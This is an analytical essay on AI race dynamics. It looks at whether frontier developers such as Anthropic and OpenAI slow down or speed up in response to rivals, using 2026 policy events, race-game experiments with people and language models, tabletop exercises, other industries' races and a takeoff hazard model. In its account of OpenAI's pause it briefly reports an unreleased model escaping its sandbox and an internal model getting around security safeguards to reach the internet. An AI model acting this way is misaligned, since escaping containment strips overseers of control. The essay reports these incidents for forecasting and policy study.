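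| **A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The top row describes behavior like that of the leader in *Racing to the precipice*, which slows down for safety only as far as its lead allows. The middle row is close to the response rule in a stag hunt, where a developer tests if its rival does. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which becomes harder to get as the number of competitors grows. If each has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, independently of the others, the chance that all of them meet it is 64 percent with two competitors and 41 percent with four.

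The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the main concern in most race models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the new policy no longer rules out releasing a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. That seems right as a description of what Anthropic has promised, but it isn't a prediction that Anthropic will release one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and the July version adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

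For this missing case, a forecaster has to estimate Anthropic's response from its conduct or from a model of its incentives. It would also be a mistake to use the appendix to predict Anthropic's responses several years ahead, because Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026.

### When caution spreads

Rivals can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first safety policy. The timing is consistent with a response to Anthropic, but the British government was also pressing developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them would probably have done so anyway.

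In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei describes how this copying might work (Amodei, 2026). When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the overall effect a "race to the top".

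A forecaster could test this claim by listing practices that Anthropic introduced, finding the date on which each rival adopted them, and checking whether rivals moved sooner on practices that recruits mention. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that it measures much, because candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Mowshowitz worries more that a developer at the frontier pulls its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence. A forecast that includes only the improvement in precautions would miss the effect on the speed of AI development.

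### Shorter tests

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers were given days, down from months. The shorter reviews look like the fall in precautions that race models predict.

OpenAI gave another explanation in the same announcement. It said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it was building automated tests to keep up. Suppose a developer goes from releasing one model a year with six months of testing to releasing six models a year with one month of testing each. Testing per model falls by five sixths, but total testing stays the same. If each new model differs only slightly from the last, customers may be no worse protected.

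Even so, rivals may be the reason the developer releases six models a year. To separate the two explanations, a forecaster could compare models from the same developer and year, some released just after a rival's launch and others in quieter months. If the first group had three weeks of testing and the second had five, the two-week difference would be a first estimate of how much the developer shortens testing in response to a rival's launch. The forecaster would need to adjust for how different each model was from its predecessor and how much of the testing was automated. The comparison also requires the developer's internal schedules, because release dates alone don't show how long each model was tested.

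### A release that was already on its way

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a far lower price. A week later, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later.

R1 had no measured effect on when OpenAI released o3-mini. Three days before R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it shipped exactly two weeks after he wrote that. The release can look like a clear response to R1 because Altman announced a response and o3-mini came out within days of that announcement.

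Altman's post is still good evidence that OpenAI intended to go faster, and the company may have released other products earlier than planned. But a forecaster cannot distinguish a hurried release from one that happened to follow a rival's without knowing when OpenAI had planned it.

### OpenAI pauses after an incident

The most prominent events of 2026 suggest the opposite. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test models. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that OpenAI was also slowing releases.

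Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a delay at OpenAI in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. Either OpenAI paused twice or the reports give different dates for the same pause. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of an internal incident, and it didn't make the pause conditional on anyone else pausing.

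An event like this could be very useful for estimating how rivals respond to OpenAI, though it reveals little about how OpenAI responds to them. When two developers slow down together, it is usually hard to tell which one influenced the other. Here OpenAI slowed for a reason unrelated to Anthropic's speed. If Anthropic then sped up, it was probably taking the chance to extend its lead, and if it slowed down, it may have been pacing.

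Unfortunately, Anthropic also learned something about the danger from the incident. A developer that saw a rival's model escape might slow down because it now feared that its own model could escape, whatever the rival did next. The best comparison would be with an interruption that revealed nothing about safety, such as a fire at a data centre.

Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November, 15 weeks after Heath's report, and released new models in the meantime. There is no public sign that it quickly sped up or slowed down in response, although these dates don't show how fast its research went.

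### Who called for a slowdown first

The September dates don't fit very well with the idea that rivals were responding to a call from Amodei.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 9 September, Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was in the news by 12 September.

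By 14 September, Altman was publicly backing pacing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the call. But Altman had been discussing much the same idea before the essay appeared, so the essay better explains when he voiced support than what he supported. They may all also have been reacting to the same incidents and pressure from employees.

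The steps each developer offered to take alone differed from those it wanted everyone to take. The pause that Altman discussed with staff depended on other developers joining. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, a step that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged across the industry. The plan left the pace of development and cooperation with China on safety to governments and industry acting together.

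A developer in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would want a binding rule that covers everyone, so we can't tell from calls for such a rule which game developers think they are in. It would be more informative to know whether a developer would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too and faced no penalty for breaking the agreement. It would do so in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

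Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in internal safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due. The failed tests are enough to explain OpenAI's unilateral decision to shelve the model, though the calls to slow down may have made the company less willing to overlook them. Knowing whether OpenAI had released an earlier model with similar results would help test this.

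### Anthropic's six weeks

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic aimed to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could be extended.

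Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more to a forecast than the delay, because while they last they raise the share of technical staff working on safety and security. The forecaster also needs to know the total technical staff, since 100 people would be 10 percent of 1,000 but only 2.5 percent of 4,000.

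The article's headline refers to a pause in releasing a model, but the text describes a delay in training. A forecaster who recorded the event as a six-week delay in release could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic can still release models it has already pretrained, and it may make up some of the lost time by using more chips.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead and its rivals kept going, the delay halved its lead.

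But a commenter on that post said that OpenAI also had to slow down by about the same amount, because of its safety problems in the autumn. If so, both companies lost about six weeks and the gap stayed at three months. Anthropic may even have felt able to wait because OpenAI had slowed, which would make the delay a strategic response, though Amodei doesn't give that as a reason.

If a forecaster gave this explanation a 20 percent chance, Anthropic would match a rival's delay week for week in a fifth of the model's runs and ignore the delay in the rest.

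### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

The essay also offers rare evidence of how much a developer's restraint depends on its rivals. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

The same person proposed both numbers in the same essay, so a difference in attitude or perceived danger can't explain the gap. Taken at face value, the numbers mean that Anthropic will do alone 16 to 23 percent of what it would accept if everyone had to do it.

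The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the shorter one applies to every model that advances the frontier and the longer one only to a significantly more powerful model. If Anthropic trained six frontier models in a year and only one triggered the law, it would wait a total of 84 days under its own rule and 60 to 90 under the law. Anthropic also calls its version an experiment, and a company might start with a short trial for purely practical reasons. The ratio is a useful starting point for a response rule, but it is very uncertain.

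### A reply within hours

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. It appeared hours after Amodei's essay, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

The timing allows a rough estimate of the probability that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI publishes an essay like this once every two months. If it was not responding, the chance of both essays appearing on the same day was about 1 in 60. If it was responding, the chance might be 1 in 5, or 12 times as high. A forecaster who started at even odds would then be 92 percent sure that OpenAI was responding.

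However, Landymore also mentions that 30 November was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, which gave OpenAI its own reason to publish that day. If the anniversary raises the chance of a coincidence to 1 in 10, the forecaster should be only 67 percent sure. (I have made the inputs simple, and someone who knew OpenAI's publishing habits could do better.)

More importantly, the essay describes limits that OpenAI would like developers to share, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained more slowly, which forecasters need to know. By 5 December, five days later, it was too early to tell whether Anthropic's delay had caused any rival to slow down or speed up.

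### Escaping a race, or winning one

The more generous of two common readings is that developers are stuck in a race they would like to leave. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake, because it would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. If a joint slowdown raised the chance to 90 percent, Anthropic could consistently ask for one while continuing to race.

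Some of the evidence fits this reading. OpenAI paused before its chief executive called for a joint slowdown. Anthropic moved staff away from the teams that build its models. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company trying to protect its profits would not obviously ask for either.

On the other reading, slowing down benefits a leading developer commercially. A large company can afford mandatory audits and risk assessments more easily than a new one can. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial offering as the largest on record. Anthropic's shares rose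 about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

A pause may also set a developer back less than it seems. When Altman was discussing one in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training, in which case the "delay" would be part of the normal cycle.

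Anthropic was also under public pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. A company under such pressure might slow down even if it ignored its rivals.

The rise in the share price isn't evidence about Amodei's motives. Investors may have approved of the delay because they saw a commercial trick, or because they think safe models sell better. They may instead have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little.

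If Anthropic resumed at full speed after a rival pulled ahead, that also would not show whether it had been sincere, because a sincere developer would do the same if it feared losing the race to someone more reckless.

Anthropic's own records would be better evidence. If documents from before November show a planned start date for pretraining, and the chips then went to safety work or stood idle, the delay was real. If the chips instead went to training other models on a schedule set months earlier, the delay probably wasn't real. The evaluators now working inside the company could check this without publishing anything about how the models work.

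The details of the rules a developer supports can also help show its motives. A waiting period for the most powerful models mainly slows the leading developer, while expensive paperwork mainly hurts small ones. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would therefore push for the paperwork and resist the waiting period. Amodei supports both kinds of rule, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. This counts somewhat against a purely commercial motive, though supporting a law is easy when it may never pass.

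The strongest test of a developer's calls for a slowdown would be a real offer from rivals to slow down jointly in a way outsiders could verify. A developer looking for a way out of the race should accept, even when it was ahead, while one that had been using the calls to gain an advantage would find reasons to wait until the terms suited it. A smaller test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development that month.

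Forecasters can use these events without being certain about developers' motives. Both kinds of developer slow down when they have little to lose by it, and both ask for rules that bind their rivals. They behave differently when restraint would set them back significantly, but the table below includes no case of a developer holding back for long while a close rival pulled ahead.

| Event | Possible response to a rival | Direction | Strength of the causal inference |
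|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic, from 2023** | Copying a rival's policy | More precautions | Moderate, because governments were asking for the same thing |
| **OpenAI promises earlier releases after DeepSeek's R1, January 2025** | Hurrying to stay ahead | Faster release | Strong for the intention, but o3-mini kept to its earlier schedule |
| **OpenAI shortens testing, reported by April 2025** | Saving time under competition | Fewer precautions per model | Weak to moderate, because models became more frequent and tests more automated |
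| **OpenAI adds its clause on risky rivals, April 2025** | Relaxing requirements after a rival's release | Fewer precautions | Strong as evidence of what OpenAI may do, weak on whether it will |
| **Anthropic removes its pause commitment, February 2026** | Expecting less careful rivals to continue | Weaker commitment to pause | Fairly strong, because Anthropic gave this reason among others |
| **OpenAI pauses training, August 2026** | None apparent | Slower development | Very weak, because an incident explains it |
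| **Altman backs pacing, September 2026** | Answering Amodei's essay | Slower, in words | Weak, because Altman had raised a joint pause before |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | Joining a wider slowdown | Later release | Weak, because the model fell short in safety tests |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026** | Using the room left by OpenAI's slower autumn | Slower development | Weak, because Amodei gives other reasons and critics suggest more |
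| **OpenAI publishes its own essay the same day** | Answering Anthropic | Slower, in words | Moderate for the timing, none yet for its speed |

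## Evidence from experiments, exercises and earlier technology races

Forecasters can rarely separate an AI developer's response to a rival from its response to an incident, a new law or a better technique. Experimenters can, because they control what each player sees, but their players don't run AI companies. Some races in other industries and sciences left much better records than AI developers have.

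### A race between two strangers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. They recruited people online and paired them, and 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

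Playing unsafe also earned more in every round. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

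At the end, only a player who had won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and risk.

The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

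| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival that is always safe | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60. The data didn't support it, as the two groups differed by 0.6 percentage points, or about 0.03 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the result is still compatible with a true difference of five points in either direction, so the experiment rules out only a large effect.

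The fourth column suggests one reason for the result. A single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize from a rival that is always safe, and it is worth almost as much when the maximum risk is 90 percent as when it is 60 percent. The maximum risk matters a lot to a player who plans to be unsafe throughout, but very little to one who only wants to get half a step ahead.

People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

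### Copying a rival and falling behind

The more useful results for a forecaster come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the main estimates, this would raise a person's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to between 65 and 70 percent. The model the researchers had registered in advance gives only 57 percent, and that increase narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

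Even the smaller estimate may reflect more than copying. If a player chooses Unsafe out of habit and the opponent copies, the player's next Unsafe choice looks like a copy of the opponent's. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading their estimates as the causal effect of one round's choice on the next. A cleaner test would have a computer play the opponent and choose its moves at random.

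The paper's title refers to the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. If both players had just been safe, being a full step behind raised a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A forecaster should therefore put more weight on the copying than on the effect of falling behind.

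Every participant in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer gains its first rival. It measures how people respond to a rival's actions, whereas many worked examples in race models concern a rival's arrival.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had seven language models play the same game in August. Each model played 60 complete sets of moves, and the researchers compared the models' first five rounds with the human players'.

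People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Model averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two.

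GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but it responded much less to the opponent's last move. That move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model fitted to people's choices, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A forecaster who used GPT-5.4-nano in place of people would get the average right but miss most of their tendency to copy an opponent's last move, which is the behavior a race model has to capture.

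The instructions given to a model can also affect its play more than the game does. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. (Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.) So if a forecaster simulates a developer by telling a language model that the developer's chief executive is bold, the results will mostly reflect that description.

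It also isn't certain that the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, but not on the seven models they compared with people. Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

### From players to companies

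Participants in these races spent about 20 minutes on a task that paid a few pounds. They had no customers, lawyers or safety staff, and each decision took one person at most two minutes. A developer that wants to shorten its testing needs several groups to agree, and some of those people may object or talk to journalists. This probably makes companies slower than individuals to copy a rival.

On the other hand, a company can lose far more than £2 by coming second, and competition may already have removed the more cautious companies. The experiment doesn't settle which consideration matters more. But people in it copied unsafe choices without any of the ideology, investors or personal feuds that surround real AI developers, so those factors are less necessary to explain racing.

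### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator decides what their choices lead to. Players can do things that a simple game doesn't allow, such as stealing a rival's model or offering a treaty.

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run its exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

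Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. In some games, governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power.

These outcomes don't give reliable probabilities. If "a few" means three games out of 30, the usual 95 percent interval for the chance of a world war runs from 2 to 27 percent. Even that interval assumes the games are random draws from the real future, but the designers chose the starting point, the facilitators judged what would work, and the players knew it was an exercise. Since every game begins with a close race and a successful theft, thirty more would provide no evidence about how developers behave when the leader is a year ahead and its models are secure.

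*Intelligence Rising* is an exercise in which players act as states and as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them.

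Games in which an agreement collapses halfway through are useful to a forecaster whose model includes racing and pacing but not that kind of collapse. They don't show how often real agreements would collapse, and facilitators are also more likely to remember a dramatic betrayal than a game in which an agreement worked.

How these exercises turn out also depends on who plays. A participant in one thought the Chinese side had been less bold than it could have been, and wanted to try again with a more aggressive push for an early deal. A different group might have made that push the first time.

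Exercises could measure a response if their designers changed one thing at a time. For example, they could randomly choose half the games to have a rival one month behind and the other half to have a rival twelve months behind, then count how often the leader slows down in each group. With 20 games in each group, a difference of 12 slowdowns to 6 could still be due to chance, so even this test would need more games than most groups have run. Until someone runs such a test, forecasters can use exercises to decide which responses to include in a model, but have to estimate the probabilities of those responses from other sources.

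### Protein structures solved in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers have to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution (the amount of fine detail in the experimental data).

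Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to study whether competition makes science worse. They defined each structure's potential as the number of citations they predicted it would attract, using only facts known before anyone started work on it. They counted a structure as contested if another team was working on an identical one at the same time.

Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be contested than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

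The contested races alone can't account for such a large fall in quality. If all of it came from the extra 4 percent of structures, each would have to be 17.5 standard deviations worse, which is implausible. Teams in this field can't see each other's progress, so anyone working on an important protein has reason to hurry, whether or not a rival exists. Much of the fall is therefore probably due to scientists hurrying to beat rivals they only imagine.

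The scientists also seem to overestimate the threat from rivals. According to iSchools' summary of Hill and Stein's work, 877 structural biologists overestimated both their chance of being beaten and how much it would harm them. On average, they put the chance at 27 percent.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls with potential only because important proteins are harder to solve. They compared ordinary teams with publicly funded structural genomics groups, which deposit many structures and care less about publishing first. Difficulty alone should make quality fall just as steeply in both, but it fell more steeply among the ordinary teams. This suggests that competition contributes, although some of the 0.7 may still have other causes.

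In a 2024 version of the paper, Hill and Stein made another check by comparing human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. The human proteins were slightly less complex on average, but their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

The published paper adds a survey experiment in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed to researchers in several fields. Researchers who believed they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, but the random assignment rules out the project's difficulty as an explanation. Together, the survey and the archive data are the best evidence outside the laboratory that rivalry reduces care as well as increasing speed.

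The reward for finishing first wasn't especially large. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the team that came second got 21 percent fewer citations and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the second team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Scientists still rushed, probably because a mediocre structure does little harm to those who publish it and other people have to deal with its flaws.

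Other teams eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Forecasters can't assume that a better version of an AI model would make up for irreversible harm caused by an earlier one.

### Disk drives and new drugs

There are far fewer empirical studies of innovation races than theoretical ones. Hill and Stein name three notable empirical studies, and two of them, both from the 1990s, are directly relevant to how companies react to each other.

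Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) covers makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988. Lerner measured progress by how densely a drive stored data, and rivalry by how far a company trailed the leader. Companies behind the leader tended to innovate more than the leader. Trailing therefore seems to have sped up innovation, contrary to patent-race models in which a follower gives up.

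This pattern may arise partly because a company that is behind can copy what the leader has already shown to be possible. An AI developer that is behind can do the same, so its faster progress is only weak evidence that it has decided to work harder. The direction of Lerner's effect carries over to AI, but its size is hard to translate because storage density has no obvious equivalent in AI.

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied drug discovery in *Racing to Invest?* (1994). They used internal records on the research programmes of ten large pharmaceutical companies to compare each company's investment with what its rivals were doing in the same field. They found little sign of racing. Investment was only weakly related to rivals' investment, and depended more on scientific opportunity, the company's own strengths and the difficulty of changing a budget quickly. Companies tended to make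 more discoveries when their rivals did, which suggests that they were learning from one another.

Their result is a reason for caution when interpreting AI spending. If a new technique makes larger training runs more profitable, two developers might each add $10 billion to their budgets without considering the other. A forecaster who fits one developer's spending to the other's would conclude that each matches its rival dollar for dollar, when neither responded to the other at all. A failed funding round that affected only one developer would give a better estimate of how its rival responds.

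Neither study measures safety. A drug company that hurries its research must still put the drug through regulated trials before selling it, so even a strong effect on research spending wouldn't show that patients were less protected.

### What carries over to AI developers

| Race | Rivals | Can they see each other's progress? | What second place costs | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
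| **Experiment** | One | Yes, after every round | The whole prize | The careless player, if it wins or ties |
| **Protein structures** | Often unknown | No | About a fifth of the citations | Mostly other scientists |
| **Disk drives** | Dozens | Yes, once a drive is on sale | Some sales, with another model to follow | Mostly the maker and its customers |
| **Drug discovery** | Several large companies | Partly, through patents and papers | Often part of the market | Patients, with some of it returned to the company by courts and regulators |
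| **Frontier AI** | A handful | Released models yes, internal ones mostly no | Disputed | The developer for ordinary failures, everyone for a catastrophe |

This evidence is least informative about the effect of the number of rivals. Nobody in the human experiment played against two opponents. Pham and colleagues ran races of three, four and five language models, and GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. Forecasters still have to rely on theory to estimate how a third developer would affect safety, and they should state this in their forecasts.

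The protein results are worth taking seriously because AI developers have to guess what their rivals are training internally, and can easily imagine competition that doesn't exist. A response rule should therefore depend on the lead a developer believes it has. If a developer is four months ahead but thinks it is two months ahead, it will test for as long as it would with a two-month lead. An outside evaluator who corrected that belief could lengthen testing even if nobody's views on safety changed.

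Competitors should respond more strongly when the prize is larger, and many people at AI developers expect a prize much larger than a fifth of the citations. But scientists cut corners even for that fifth, so a forecaster shouldn't conclude that developers will be careful just because the market has room for several of them. The consequences of carelessness matter at least as much as the number of developers the market can support.

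In the experiment, unsafe players endangered only themselves. An AI catastrophe would also harm careful developers, so they gain less from caution when a rival is already reckless, as in Abraham and colleagues' game. They also have more reason to negotiate, which the volunteers couldn't do. Without an agreement, AI developers could therefore copy their rivals more than the volunteers did.

### How strong a response to assume

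A convenient measure of response strength is the share of a rival's change that a developer matches. If a rival cuts its testing by four weeks and the developer cuts its own by one week in response, the strength is 0.25.

In the experiment, a player's chance of being unsafe rose by 7 to 20 percentage points when an opponent went from safe to unsafe, which gives rough response strengths of 0.07 to 0.20. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between 0 and 0.25. Applying these figures to weeks of testing assumes that developers cut testing in the same proportion as players switched choices, which nobody has checked.

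*Racing to the precipice* implies a much stronger response, with a strength of 1 when capabilities are public and small leads decide the race. To stay in front under those conditions, a leader has to give up a week of precautions whenever its rival does.

In the table, both developers start with eight weeks of testing. The third column shows how one developer responds if its rival cuts testing to four weeks. In the last column, a price war leads each developer to cut one week independently of the other, and then each responds to the other's cuts until neither wants to change again.

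| Response strength | Basis | Testing after the rival's cut | Each developer's total cut in the price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Drug companies' weak reactions, and the bottom of the experimental range | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| **0.15** | Middle of the experimental estimates | 7.4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| **0.5** | Judgement, allowing for a larger prize and shared harm | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **1** | *Racing to the precipice*, with public capabilities | 4 weeks | All 8 weeks |

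A forecaster could defend any value from 0 to 0.5, and 0.15 is a reasonable place to start. Values near 1 are worth running as a stress test, but none of the studies of people or companies described here supports a central estimate that high. A forecaster who chooses 0.5 should say that more than half of that value rests on judgement.

If a developer tests for longer after a rival's model causes an accident, the forecaster should model the extra testing separately, as a response to news about the danger, rather than use a negative strength.

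The evidence supports at most a direction for how developers change their speed in response to rivals, not the size of the change. Disk drive makers that were behind innovated more, while drug companies hardly reacted to rivals' spending. A forecaster could assume that a developer that is behind will maintain its speed or increase it modestly, and should assume that it will give up only if there is specific evidence, such as the developer running out of money.

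## Fitting a race model to a takeoff forecast

The experiments and industrial records don't settle how much a developer changes its speed when a rival does. A forecaster can instead estimate this by adding rivals who compete for a prize to an existing forecast and calculating how fast they would choose to go. Gan does this for the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The model solves a game for developers' research shares, holding their safety shares and the growth of their computing power fixed.

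### From computing power to hazard

Every developer in the model has the same computing power, which doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Each divides it among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A racing developer gives these 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively.

Capability, F, is 0 at the start of the takeoff period and 1 at the end. It rises at a speed of

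φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the research share, K is computing power and φ(F) is the productivity of research. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the research. The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the speed. With half its computing power in research, a developer covers the first half of the scale in about 15 months and the second half in about 3.

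If a developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, its takeoff period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because it has more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability than it would otherwise have had.

Meanwhile the developer accumulates safety knowledge, S, at a rate of 0.086 a month. The hazard at any moment is

(danger of having a model this capable + danger of improving it × speed of improvement) × e^(−S).

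A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent. At full speed, the hazard still totals 1.39 over the 18 months, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months. The model includes no hazard after the takeoff period, on the assumption that an AI still under control by then can help align its successors.

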